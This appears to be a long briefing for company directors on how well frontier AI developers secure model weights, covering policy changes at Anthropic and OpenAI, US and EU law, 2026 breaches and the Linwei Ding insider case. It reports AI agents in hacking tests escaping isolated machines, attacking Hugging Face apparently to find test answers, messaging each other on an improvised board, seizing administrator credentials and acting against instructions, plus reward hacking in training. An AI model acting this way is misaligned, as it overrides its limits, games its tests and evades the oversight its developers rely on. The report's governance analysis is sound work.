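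The standard therefore covers somebody in the finance department but not an engineer who works on the model every day. Anthropic had earlier published a plan to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access that a colleague must approve. That is a good control, but the exclusion also applies to the people who use it.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's log of changes. The weapons threat that triggers ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that relatively few employees could steal the model, so they did not change the risk much. ASL-3 had a second trigger, a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry about such a model was that it might sabotage the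 company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

Critics were unconvinced. A thief may want a model for its commercial value, and the stolen model could then spread to people who want weapons. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to see how a company could be highly protected against organised crime if it did not plan for someone with that employee's access. The standard also had to last until a model reached the next threshold, when the model might be able to do far more than junior research. Anthropic did not publish how many people had the relevant access, so outsiders could not tell whether the footnote excluded a few dozen people or most of the technical staff.

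The critics' second argument seems to me the strongest, and it does not depend on any view about weapons.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic changed the wording because it had found it could not meet the old standard. No public evidence settles this, and the company could have met the old standard but still thought it badly written. When a board is asked to narrow a security standard a week before a launch, it should ask for the latest assessment against the old wording before approving the change.

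### Who counts as an insider?

In November 2025, a second dispute arose over the people who run the computers. Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic's policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered.

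Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead said the attack was out of scope because of the May footnote. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, including a supplier's staff, citing a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

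Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading stretched the word "insider" a long way. He estimated that it would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, which a technician can have without being authorised to access the weights themselves.

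Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording and that he had come to doubt whether the policy should be so detailed.

Informed people read the same published standard and disagreed about whether it covered the staff of three of the world's largest companies. That disagreement matters to a director even without proof that anyone could steal the weights. The practical remedy is to ask management how many people at the company and at each supplier fall outside the standard.

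The similar names add to the confusion. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different levels, so a director who hears "level three" should ask which one is meant. RAND's SL3 covers some insiders who have significant access, but Anthropic's ASL-3 has not covered them since May 2025.

### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised at least an ASL-4 security standard for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. That standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", though Anthropic had not yet defined it in detail. If the company needed ASL-3 security and could not provide it, even by interim measures, it would delete the weights and pause the training of comparable models until the standard was in place.

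Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise about states. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list includes protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit itself to reaching SL4. For the first kind of model, it plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For the second, it plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of its AI development work, and search them for signs of trouble from insiders.

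Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the higher standards. If only the careful companies paused, the careless ones would set the pace of AI development. To illustrate how hard the higher standards are to meet, Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible".

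The argument about competitors is serious, but the illustration doesn't fit the promise very well. The old policy required at least ASL-4 protection against state-level theft, and Anthropic now recommends roughly SL4 for the same kind of model. RAND's doubts in 2024 were about SL5. A company could accept that SL5 was out of reach and still commit to SL4 by a certain date.

The old promise was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had not written the standard it promised to meet, so nobody could have checked whether it complied. Anthropic also publishes more under the new policy. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must either keep to the safeguards described there or report noteworthy departures. It also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them.

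Anthropic's promise to delay now depends on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer considers its lead significant. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. In other situations, the company says it would strongly consider a pause, but it has not committed to one.

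At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's security is adequate, rather than the board. They decide this when they approve a risk report, which they then send to the board. The board also receives the internal criticism of the report, which may be more useful than the report itself. The board must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must then also approve.

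The board does have to approve any change to the policy. That gives directors real power over the next footnote, provided they read it.

Outside checks on Anthropic are limited. Outside experts must review its risk report only if the trust asks for a review, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A separate review, roughly once a year, tests whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the weights are safe.

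### OpenAI: High, Critical and the August pause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has different rules for releasing a model and for developing one. OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model with Critical capability, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

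The Critical rule suits weight security because it applies before launch, when the weights can already be stolen. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard only when it needs it, while under pressure to resume work.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee on safety and security oversees these decisions. A director on that committee should ask to see every recommendation leadership rejected, because those are the cases in which commercial and security judgements differed.

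The Critical rule had its first real test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

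OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. The company had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began to prepare a new version of the framework.

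The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to be classed that way. Two days later it began to release the model to selected customers.

This is the best public evidence that a frontier safety policy can stop work inside a company even when stopping sets the company back, which sceptics had reason to doubt. But OpenAI wrote the strengthened requirements, judged whether its own work met them, and decided when to resume.

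The August measures were also mostly meant to stop the model from doing harm, rather than to stop people from stealing its weights. OpenAI described monitors that read Astra's reasoning as it works and alert security staff to risky actions, and it promised to recommend security controls to the outside groups that test the model. Such monitors may stop a model from attacking somebody else's computers, but they will not catch an engineer who copies the weights onto a drive. Both kinds of protection are worth paying for, but when management reports that it has strengthened security since August, the board needs to ask how much of the new work protects the weights.

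### How outsiders graded the policies

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has graded all twelve policies against practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

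Security falls under risk treatment, one of four parts of the assessment. The researchers looked for "containment measures" (controls that prevent a model from being stolen or escaping), safeguards against misuse, and evidence that the safeguards work. They wanted companies to specify such measures in advance and verify them over time. The median score for risk treatment was 21%. A policy that combined the best answer any company gave to each question would have scored 54%.

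The risk-treatment score combines security with protection against misuse, so a low score doesn't show that a company's plan for securing its weights is poor. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%.

The findings on governance bear more directly on a board:

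- The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.
- Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.
- Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

A board could close these gaps by resolution in a few months, unlike the technical problems of securing weights. Banks and airlines settled similar questions long ago. The researchers make much the same point. They found that the gap between the median (20%) and the best that companies had already achieved collectively (75%) was widest in governance.

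Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Anthropic's log of changes is useful for this reason, even though the company recorded the insider exclusion there as minor. A director at any of these companies can ask for a marked-up comparison of each new version with the last.

### American law: keep to your own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The statute does not set a standard of protection, so a company can satisfy the duty to describe its approach whether it plans for criminals or for foreign intelligence services.

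The law has force because it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for a company with revenue in the billions. An official finding that the company broke its security commitments would probably harm it more, by damaging its standing with customers and governments.

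Under a law of this kind, the more precisely a company describes its security, the easier it is to show that the company fell short. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording. Promising "appropriate security controls" is legally safer than promising to defeat a named class of attacker. A board can correct for this by insisting on a precise internal standard in addition to the public one.

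Directors should also find out which document the law applies to. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, with a section on security risk management. A promise in a company's voluntary policy may be missing from the document that a regulator can enforce, so the board should be shown how the two differ.

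New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to create and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Like California's law, it does not require them to reach SL3 or any other security level.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditor checks the company only against its own plan, a company with a modest plan can pass every year and remain an easy target for a capable nation-state. A board can guard against this by asking the auditor to also report which attackers the plan would stop.

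### Europe, and a voluntary accord

European law comes closest to requiring security itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Publishing a plan is not enough to meet this duty. But the Act does not use RAND's levels or any similar scale to define "adequate".

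The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills part of the gap. A company can sign the code to help show that it complies with the Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. It must also set a "security goal" that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The company has to take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

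This may be the most useful sentence any regulator has written about weights for a director, because it requires management to name the attackers it is defending against. It also fits badly with a standard like ASL-3, which leaves out the insiders with the best access. A company could perhaps reconcile the two by dealing with those insiders elsewhere in its programme, and the board should ask to see where.

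The code does not make a signatory defend against any particular state, so two companies can still sign it and aim at different levels.

In August 2026 the European Commission sent out requests for information under these rules. The requests mean that a regulator may now ask for the evidence behind a security claim, but they are not findings of wrongdoing. Directors should see the company's answer before the regulator does, including any statement that the evidence does not exist.

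In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment rather than a fine. Directors can still make good use of it, because a chief executive who has publicly agreed to an outside auditor and a board committee will find it hard to explain why the auditor may not examine the systems that hold the weights, or why the committee may not read the auditor's findings.

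## How far does actual security fall short of what is claimed?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier AI company's private weights, and no company appears to have announced one since. But companies have disclosed other failures, most of them in 2026, in which a protection they relied on turned out to be missing.

### The public record on stolen weights

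The closest case came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). On 9 November it said that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets [passwords and digital keys], datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks blamed a criminal group seeking money.

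Intruders reached model weights at Fireworks, but these were customers' unfinished models, not a frontier company's private flagship. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, as the Russian business outlet Инк notes, so the intruders could probably have downloaded for free the models that many of these were built from.

The change between the two notices is more useful to a director. Fireworks may have been honest in October but not have finished investigating. When management says it has "no evidence" that anyone accessed the weights, it is describing what the investigation has found so far. The board should ask when the investigation will end and which logs the investigators don't have.

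Most public talk of China "stealing" American models is about *distillation*, in which a company puts a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, without ever touching the weights. Three American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but none of its five main findings on Chinese models mentions stolen weights. The report also has a classified annex, which could describe a theft known only to the intelligence agencies.

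The six Chinese companies' use of distillation is some evidence that they don't have the weights, since they probably wouldn't go to the trouble if they did. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence service, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to five companies on 30 September 2026 asking for data on attempted thefts. Alper reports that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no reply to Khanna appears to be public. Directors of these companies can get the same data from management, including data on failed attempts, whether or not the company replies to Khanna.

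### Why silence is weak evidence

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the company won't notice anything missing. It has to detect the copying itself, and skilled intruders can avoid detection for years. The hotel company Marriott disclosed in 2018 that someone had been inside one of its reservation databases since 2014. In 2023, Microsoft learned from a customer that Chinese state hackers were reading email in its cloud.

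Companies also have little duty to report the incidents they do notice. California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but its definition covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft by a foreign state that hurt no one wouldn't count, nor would a failed attempt. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, as observing that even the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would seemingly not have been reportable under the Californian, New York or Illinois laws. Voluntary disclosure can be slow. The same article describes an unreleased OpenAI model that broke out onto the internet and posted test results publicly, against instructions. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to tell the public.

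How much should a director conclude from the silence? Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a foreign state stole a particular model last year. She also thinks such a theft would become public only one time in four. (Both figures are invented.) After a year with no news, her estimate should be

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16, or 16%.

The silence has barely changed the estimated chance of theft. If the thief were instead a criminal gang that would try to sell the model or demand a ransom, the theft might become public nine times in ten. Starting from the same 20%, a year of silence would then lower the estimate to about 2%.

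The absence of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals have not been selling frontier weights, but poor evidence that spies have not stolen them. If a manager tells the board "we have never had a theft", directors should ask the manager to correct this to "we have never detected a theft" and to explain how the company would have detected one.

### What level have the companies reached?

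Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, has given the most specific estimate. In her talk *Security* (30 May 2025), she put most frontier companies at around the end of SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some companies were much lower.

She was well placed to judge, since her group then had about 40 members from across the industry. But she offered the figure as her own estimate, gave no method, and did not say which companies she meant. She also pointed out that no company states its level publicly. The estimate is now about 18 months old, and in that time a company could have moved up a level by taking security seriously, or dropped back after opening several new data centres.

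Thiergart said in the talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to stop this. This detail is more informative than the levels. A company that kept its best model on a laptop was missing one of the basic SL2 measures, even if its encryption and guards were good. Any board can find out whether this still happens without a consultant.

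*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar but looser claim of SL3 for the industry. Neither source rates a named company, and the companies have not publicly responded with their own ratings. Two informal estimates that roughly agree are better evidence than one, but these estimates may not be independent because people in this small field talk to each other.

If the estimates are about right, most companies would probably keep out an opportunistic professional, have a fair chance against a criminal syndicate, and probably lose their weights to a capable state running an ordinary operation. The industry would then fall short of the level of security, roughly SL4, that Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models, though companies would not necessarily have broken any promise.

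The shortfall is hard to see if security is compared with the exact wording of the promises, but much easier to see if it is compared with what an ordinary listener would take "secure" or "isolated" to mean. In most of the 2026 incidents, security fell short of that ordinary meaning.

### OpenAI's test machines

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face resulted from tests that OpenAI was running on machines it believed it had cut off from the internet. Some versions of the models had no safety guardrails, because the tests were meant to measure how well they could hack.

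The models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with the site's public models. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is more detailed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account at another service.

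OpenAI had seen signs of this before July. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to, and leaving each other messages on an improvised board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which the staff on call traced to agents using that board to move through the network. The staff decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

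The next incident matters more for the security of weights. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. The same day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself.

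Axios does not mention weights, and nobody has suggested that any left the company. A director at OpenAI would still want to know which systems those 956 secrets could open, and whether any of those systems held weights. An attacker with administrator rights and the passwords to the alarm system is close to the kind of attacker RAND tells companies to plan for at SL3.

The incident is evidence about OpenAI's internal barriers but provides little evidence about its outer ones, because the agents started on the company's own machines, with a great deal of computing power and instructions to hack things. An outsider would first have to get inside. But an employee, or someone who has taken over an employee's account, also starts inside.

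Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype model that was mainly responsible, so that its researchers could no longer use it. This protects both the weights and the outside world. OpenAI had built the model to learn from it, so giving up its use is some evidence that the company took the problem seriously.

### Anthropic's test machines

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed what had happened, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests, which were also meant to run in isolated environments. Within a week it had found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous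 Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

The incidents dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found them by reading transcripts of the tests, so it had held the evidence for up to three months without anyone looking for it.

PBS reports that Anthropic publicly defended itself by saying it tests models before release because "we don't yet know what" they are capable of. That uncertainty is a good reason to run the tests, and to check the security of the test environment first.

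On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) also mentions the pause in training. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, at about the same time, the company introduced a product for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain their data. Like OpenAI's measures that month, these were mostly meant to stop models from doing harm. They may help to protect weights where harm by models and theft of weights share a cause, such as a badly isolated network, but a director shouldn't assume that they do.

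Nine days after the post, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into someone else's systems, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. The July review had missed it, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to look. But its first review was incomplete even though it followed a serious incident and the whole industry was watching, so reviews done without outside attention are unlikely to be better.

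Meta and Google have reported similar behaviour by their own agents, according to Alper, so this is not a peculiarity of two companies.

None of these incidents was a theft of weights, and companies probably guard their weights more carefully than their test machines. The incidents matter because boards are also told that the systems holding the weights are isolated, and that claim proved false here for other systems. Competent people at both companies had believed it for reasons such as a design document or a setting that someone had once checked. They had no recent test in which someone tried to get out of the system and failed. A board should ask for the results of such a test when it is told that the systems holding the weights are isolated.

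### Ways in through messages and suppliers

The earliest well-documented intrusion at a frontier company is less exotic. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Cade Metz described the case in the *New York Times* in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data was involved. (An employee later sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak.)

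Messages like these can reveal a model's architecture, which a thief needs as well as the weights. A company that protects its weights to SL3 but its messages only to SL1 therefore leaves the architecture easy to steal.

Outside researchers have shown since then that business systems remain vulnerable. In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral reported to Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems, as part of a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its staff had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which took under 12 hours to find a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

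Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral says its agents could reach meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic acknowledges access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but says no source code or weights were involved (TechRadar, *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

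Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the government, so it benefits from a dramatic finding. But Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI company Cognition, looked at the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, as Инк reports.

Anthropic's layered defences worked in part, since several days of direct attempts failed and the researchers did not get to the weights. But Cathedral's effort was far smaller than what RAND assumes for an OC3 attack. If days of work can get someone into the personnel files, a director should want to see what separates those systems from the ones that hold the weights. Salaries and private messages are also useful to anyone who wants to bribe or deceive an employee.

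OpenAI had a similar incident in July 2026, when researchers from Hacktron AI entered some of its internal systems through flaws in its developer community. OpenAI paid them a reward, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding software flaws, to only a small group of large companies, including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, because hackers could misuse it. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people were using the model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and said it had found no sign that its own systems were compromised.

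Bloomberg reported that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used legitimate access to reach Claude Mythos and then let others in. Information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers, helped them find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group made only harmless requests, such as building websites, to avoid notice. Using a model through a supplier's account doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights, and Anthropic could still close the account. But Anthropic had chosen the model's first users with great care, and within weeks people it had not approved were using the model.

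### Who noticed, and how late

| Case | What the company relied on | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Staff-only access | Not public | Staff and board heard in April 2023, the public in July 2024 |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | Machines cut off from the internet | An internal team, then a monitoring tool, then Hugging Face | About six weeks from the first sighting to the attack |
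| Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Isolated test environments | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months for the first three cases; nearly six more weeks to disclose the fourth |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | A short list of approved companies | Public through Bloomberg's source; when Anthropic first knew is unclear | Within weeks of the limited release |
| Anthropic's business software, 2026 | Suppliers' security | Cathedral; Anthropic's monitoring caught part of it | Under 12 hours to get in; access closed the day Anthropic learned of it |
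| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Control of internal credentials | Fireworks, with outside investigators | Almost five weeks from the first notice to the news about models |

The table includes only cases that became public. Companies may well have caught others quickly and never mentioned them, so the table can't be used to estimate how often detection fails.

At OpenAI, the monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, and people read it but made the wrong decision. Boards often hear how many alerts the security team handles or how fast it closes them, but these figures don't measure whether the team decided correctly. It would be more useful to have someone independent reconsider the decision to carry on after two or three serious alerts from the past year.

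A fast response also matters more with weights than in most of these cases. Anthropic could shut Cathedral out the same day and lose little, but in that time a thief with a clear path to the weights could have finished copying them.

### Why the gap opens

Some of these failures began with an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's tests were connected to the outside world because someone had misconfigured them, and exploiting the connection didn't take a sophisticated attacker. Configurations also change, so an environment that was sealed in March may have a new connection in June because an engineer needed to install something. A certificate from March is then worth very little, so the date of the last real test matters as much as its result.

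Suppliers account for several of the others. Companies tend to draw their security boundary around the systems they own, but their data and models also sit on suppliers' systems. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the company's second breach, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud company that hosted its development machines. Fireworks customers such as Uber, which had to notify nearly 150,000 drivers, therefore lost data through their supplier's supplier. When management reports a security level, it should be able to say which suppliers that level covers and how it would change if the rest were included.

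Extra copies of the weights make these problems worse, particularly on research machines, which change more often than the machines that serve the public. The copies Thiergart described on researchers' laptops were presumably there for convenience. OpenAI encrypted its prototype and took it away from researchers, which shows that a company can remove a copy when it wants to. A board could ask how many places hold the newest model's weights and how that number compares with a year ago. If management can't answer, that would itself suggest weak control over the copies.

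Exceptions made for the sake of research speed are harder to document, because companies don't publish them. The on-call decision in June is the best public example. Stopping a test causes an immediate delay that everyone on the team can see, while letting it run usually does no harm. A tired engineer who knows this will tend to let it run, even without pressure from managers. OpenAI's training seems to have had a similar problem. It sometimes rewarded models for finishing a task by exploiting a weakness in their environment when the proper tools weren't working, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can reinforce the behaviour. Directors can ask for a list of current exceptions to the rules on weights, showing who approved each one and when it ends, and check for any with no end date, which are the most worrying.

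The hardest cause to correct is that companies make true statements that cover less than listeners assume. In the Mythos case, Anthropic said it had found no compromise of its own systems. That may be accurate even though, by Bloomberg's account, strangers were using its most dangerous model, because they reached it through the supplier's systems. Similarly, "no weights were accessed" can be true of an intrusion that exposed the passwords to the machines that store the weights. Lawyers and press officers word these statements carefully, and boards often receive the same wording.

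A director can test a security claim by asking what would make it false. If management says that the weights are isolated, the director can ask whether that would be untrue if they could be reached through a contractor's laptop, if a cloud provider held a copy, or if someone had connected a test machine to the internet for an afternoon. If management answers that all of these are out of scope, the claim may be correct even though the isolation it describes offers very little protection.

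## Could an insider take the weights?

A researcher on the newest model already has a login, knows where the weights are stored, and may move them between machines as part of the job. An outside attacker would first have to gain that access and knowledge.

Insiders misuse their access for different reasons. An angry employee may want to hurt the company, while a bribed one wants the money. A coerced employee may be loyal but give in to threats against a brother in a foreign prison. A planted employee took the job to steal. A careless employee means no harm but might copy a model to a laptop to finish an experiment, then lose the laptop. No single measure deals with all of them. Security training helps with carelessness, but a planted employee also learns from it where the defences are.

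An outsider who steals an employee's credentials can log in as that employee. The server checks a password, a code from a phone and perhaps the identity of the laptop. If these are correct, it opens the files and records the employee's name in the log, whoever is logging in. Limiting what each employee can do therefore also protects against hackers, so the limits are useful even if all the staff are trustworthy.

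SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop any insiders at all. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about research know-how agreed that spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures are highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That judgment applies only partly to weights, because people can't pass them on in conversation as they can know-how.

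### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at a frontier AI company is probably Linwei Ding's. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs AI chips in Google's supercomputing data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential information about them.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines and network cards around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges concern trade secrets of this kind and do not mention stolen model weights.

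About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents said that its team had experience with Google's computing platform and that they "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

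Google had plenty of controls, and the indictment describes both the controls and how Ding got past them.

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work related to the trade secrets could open them | Ding's work did |
| A data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers out of the network | Ding pasted the contents into a notes application, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those |
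| Google logged what employees did on its network, including file transfers | Google found the 2022–23 uploads only when it searched his history in late December 2023 |
| Staff had to scan a badge to enter the building | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days while he was in China |
| Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China | Ding still managed to upload files from there in December 2023, though Google detected it |
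| Staff agreed to keep secrets and not to work for competitors | Ding signed the agreement and told Google about neither Chinese company |

Google should have suspended Ding's access and searched his history after the December upload. When an investigator asked him about it on 8 December, Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads, although it had logs of them. On about 29 December, it learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access and searched his history only then, 19 months after the first upload, when he had already resigned.

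Prosecutors presented evidence at the trial that Ding had downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

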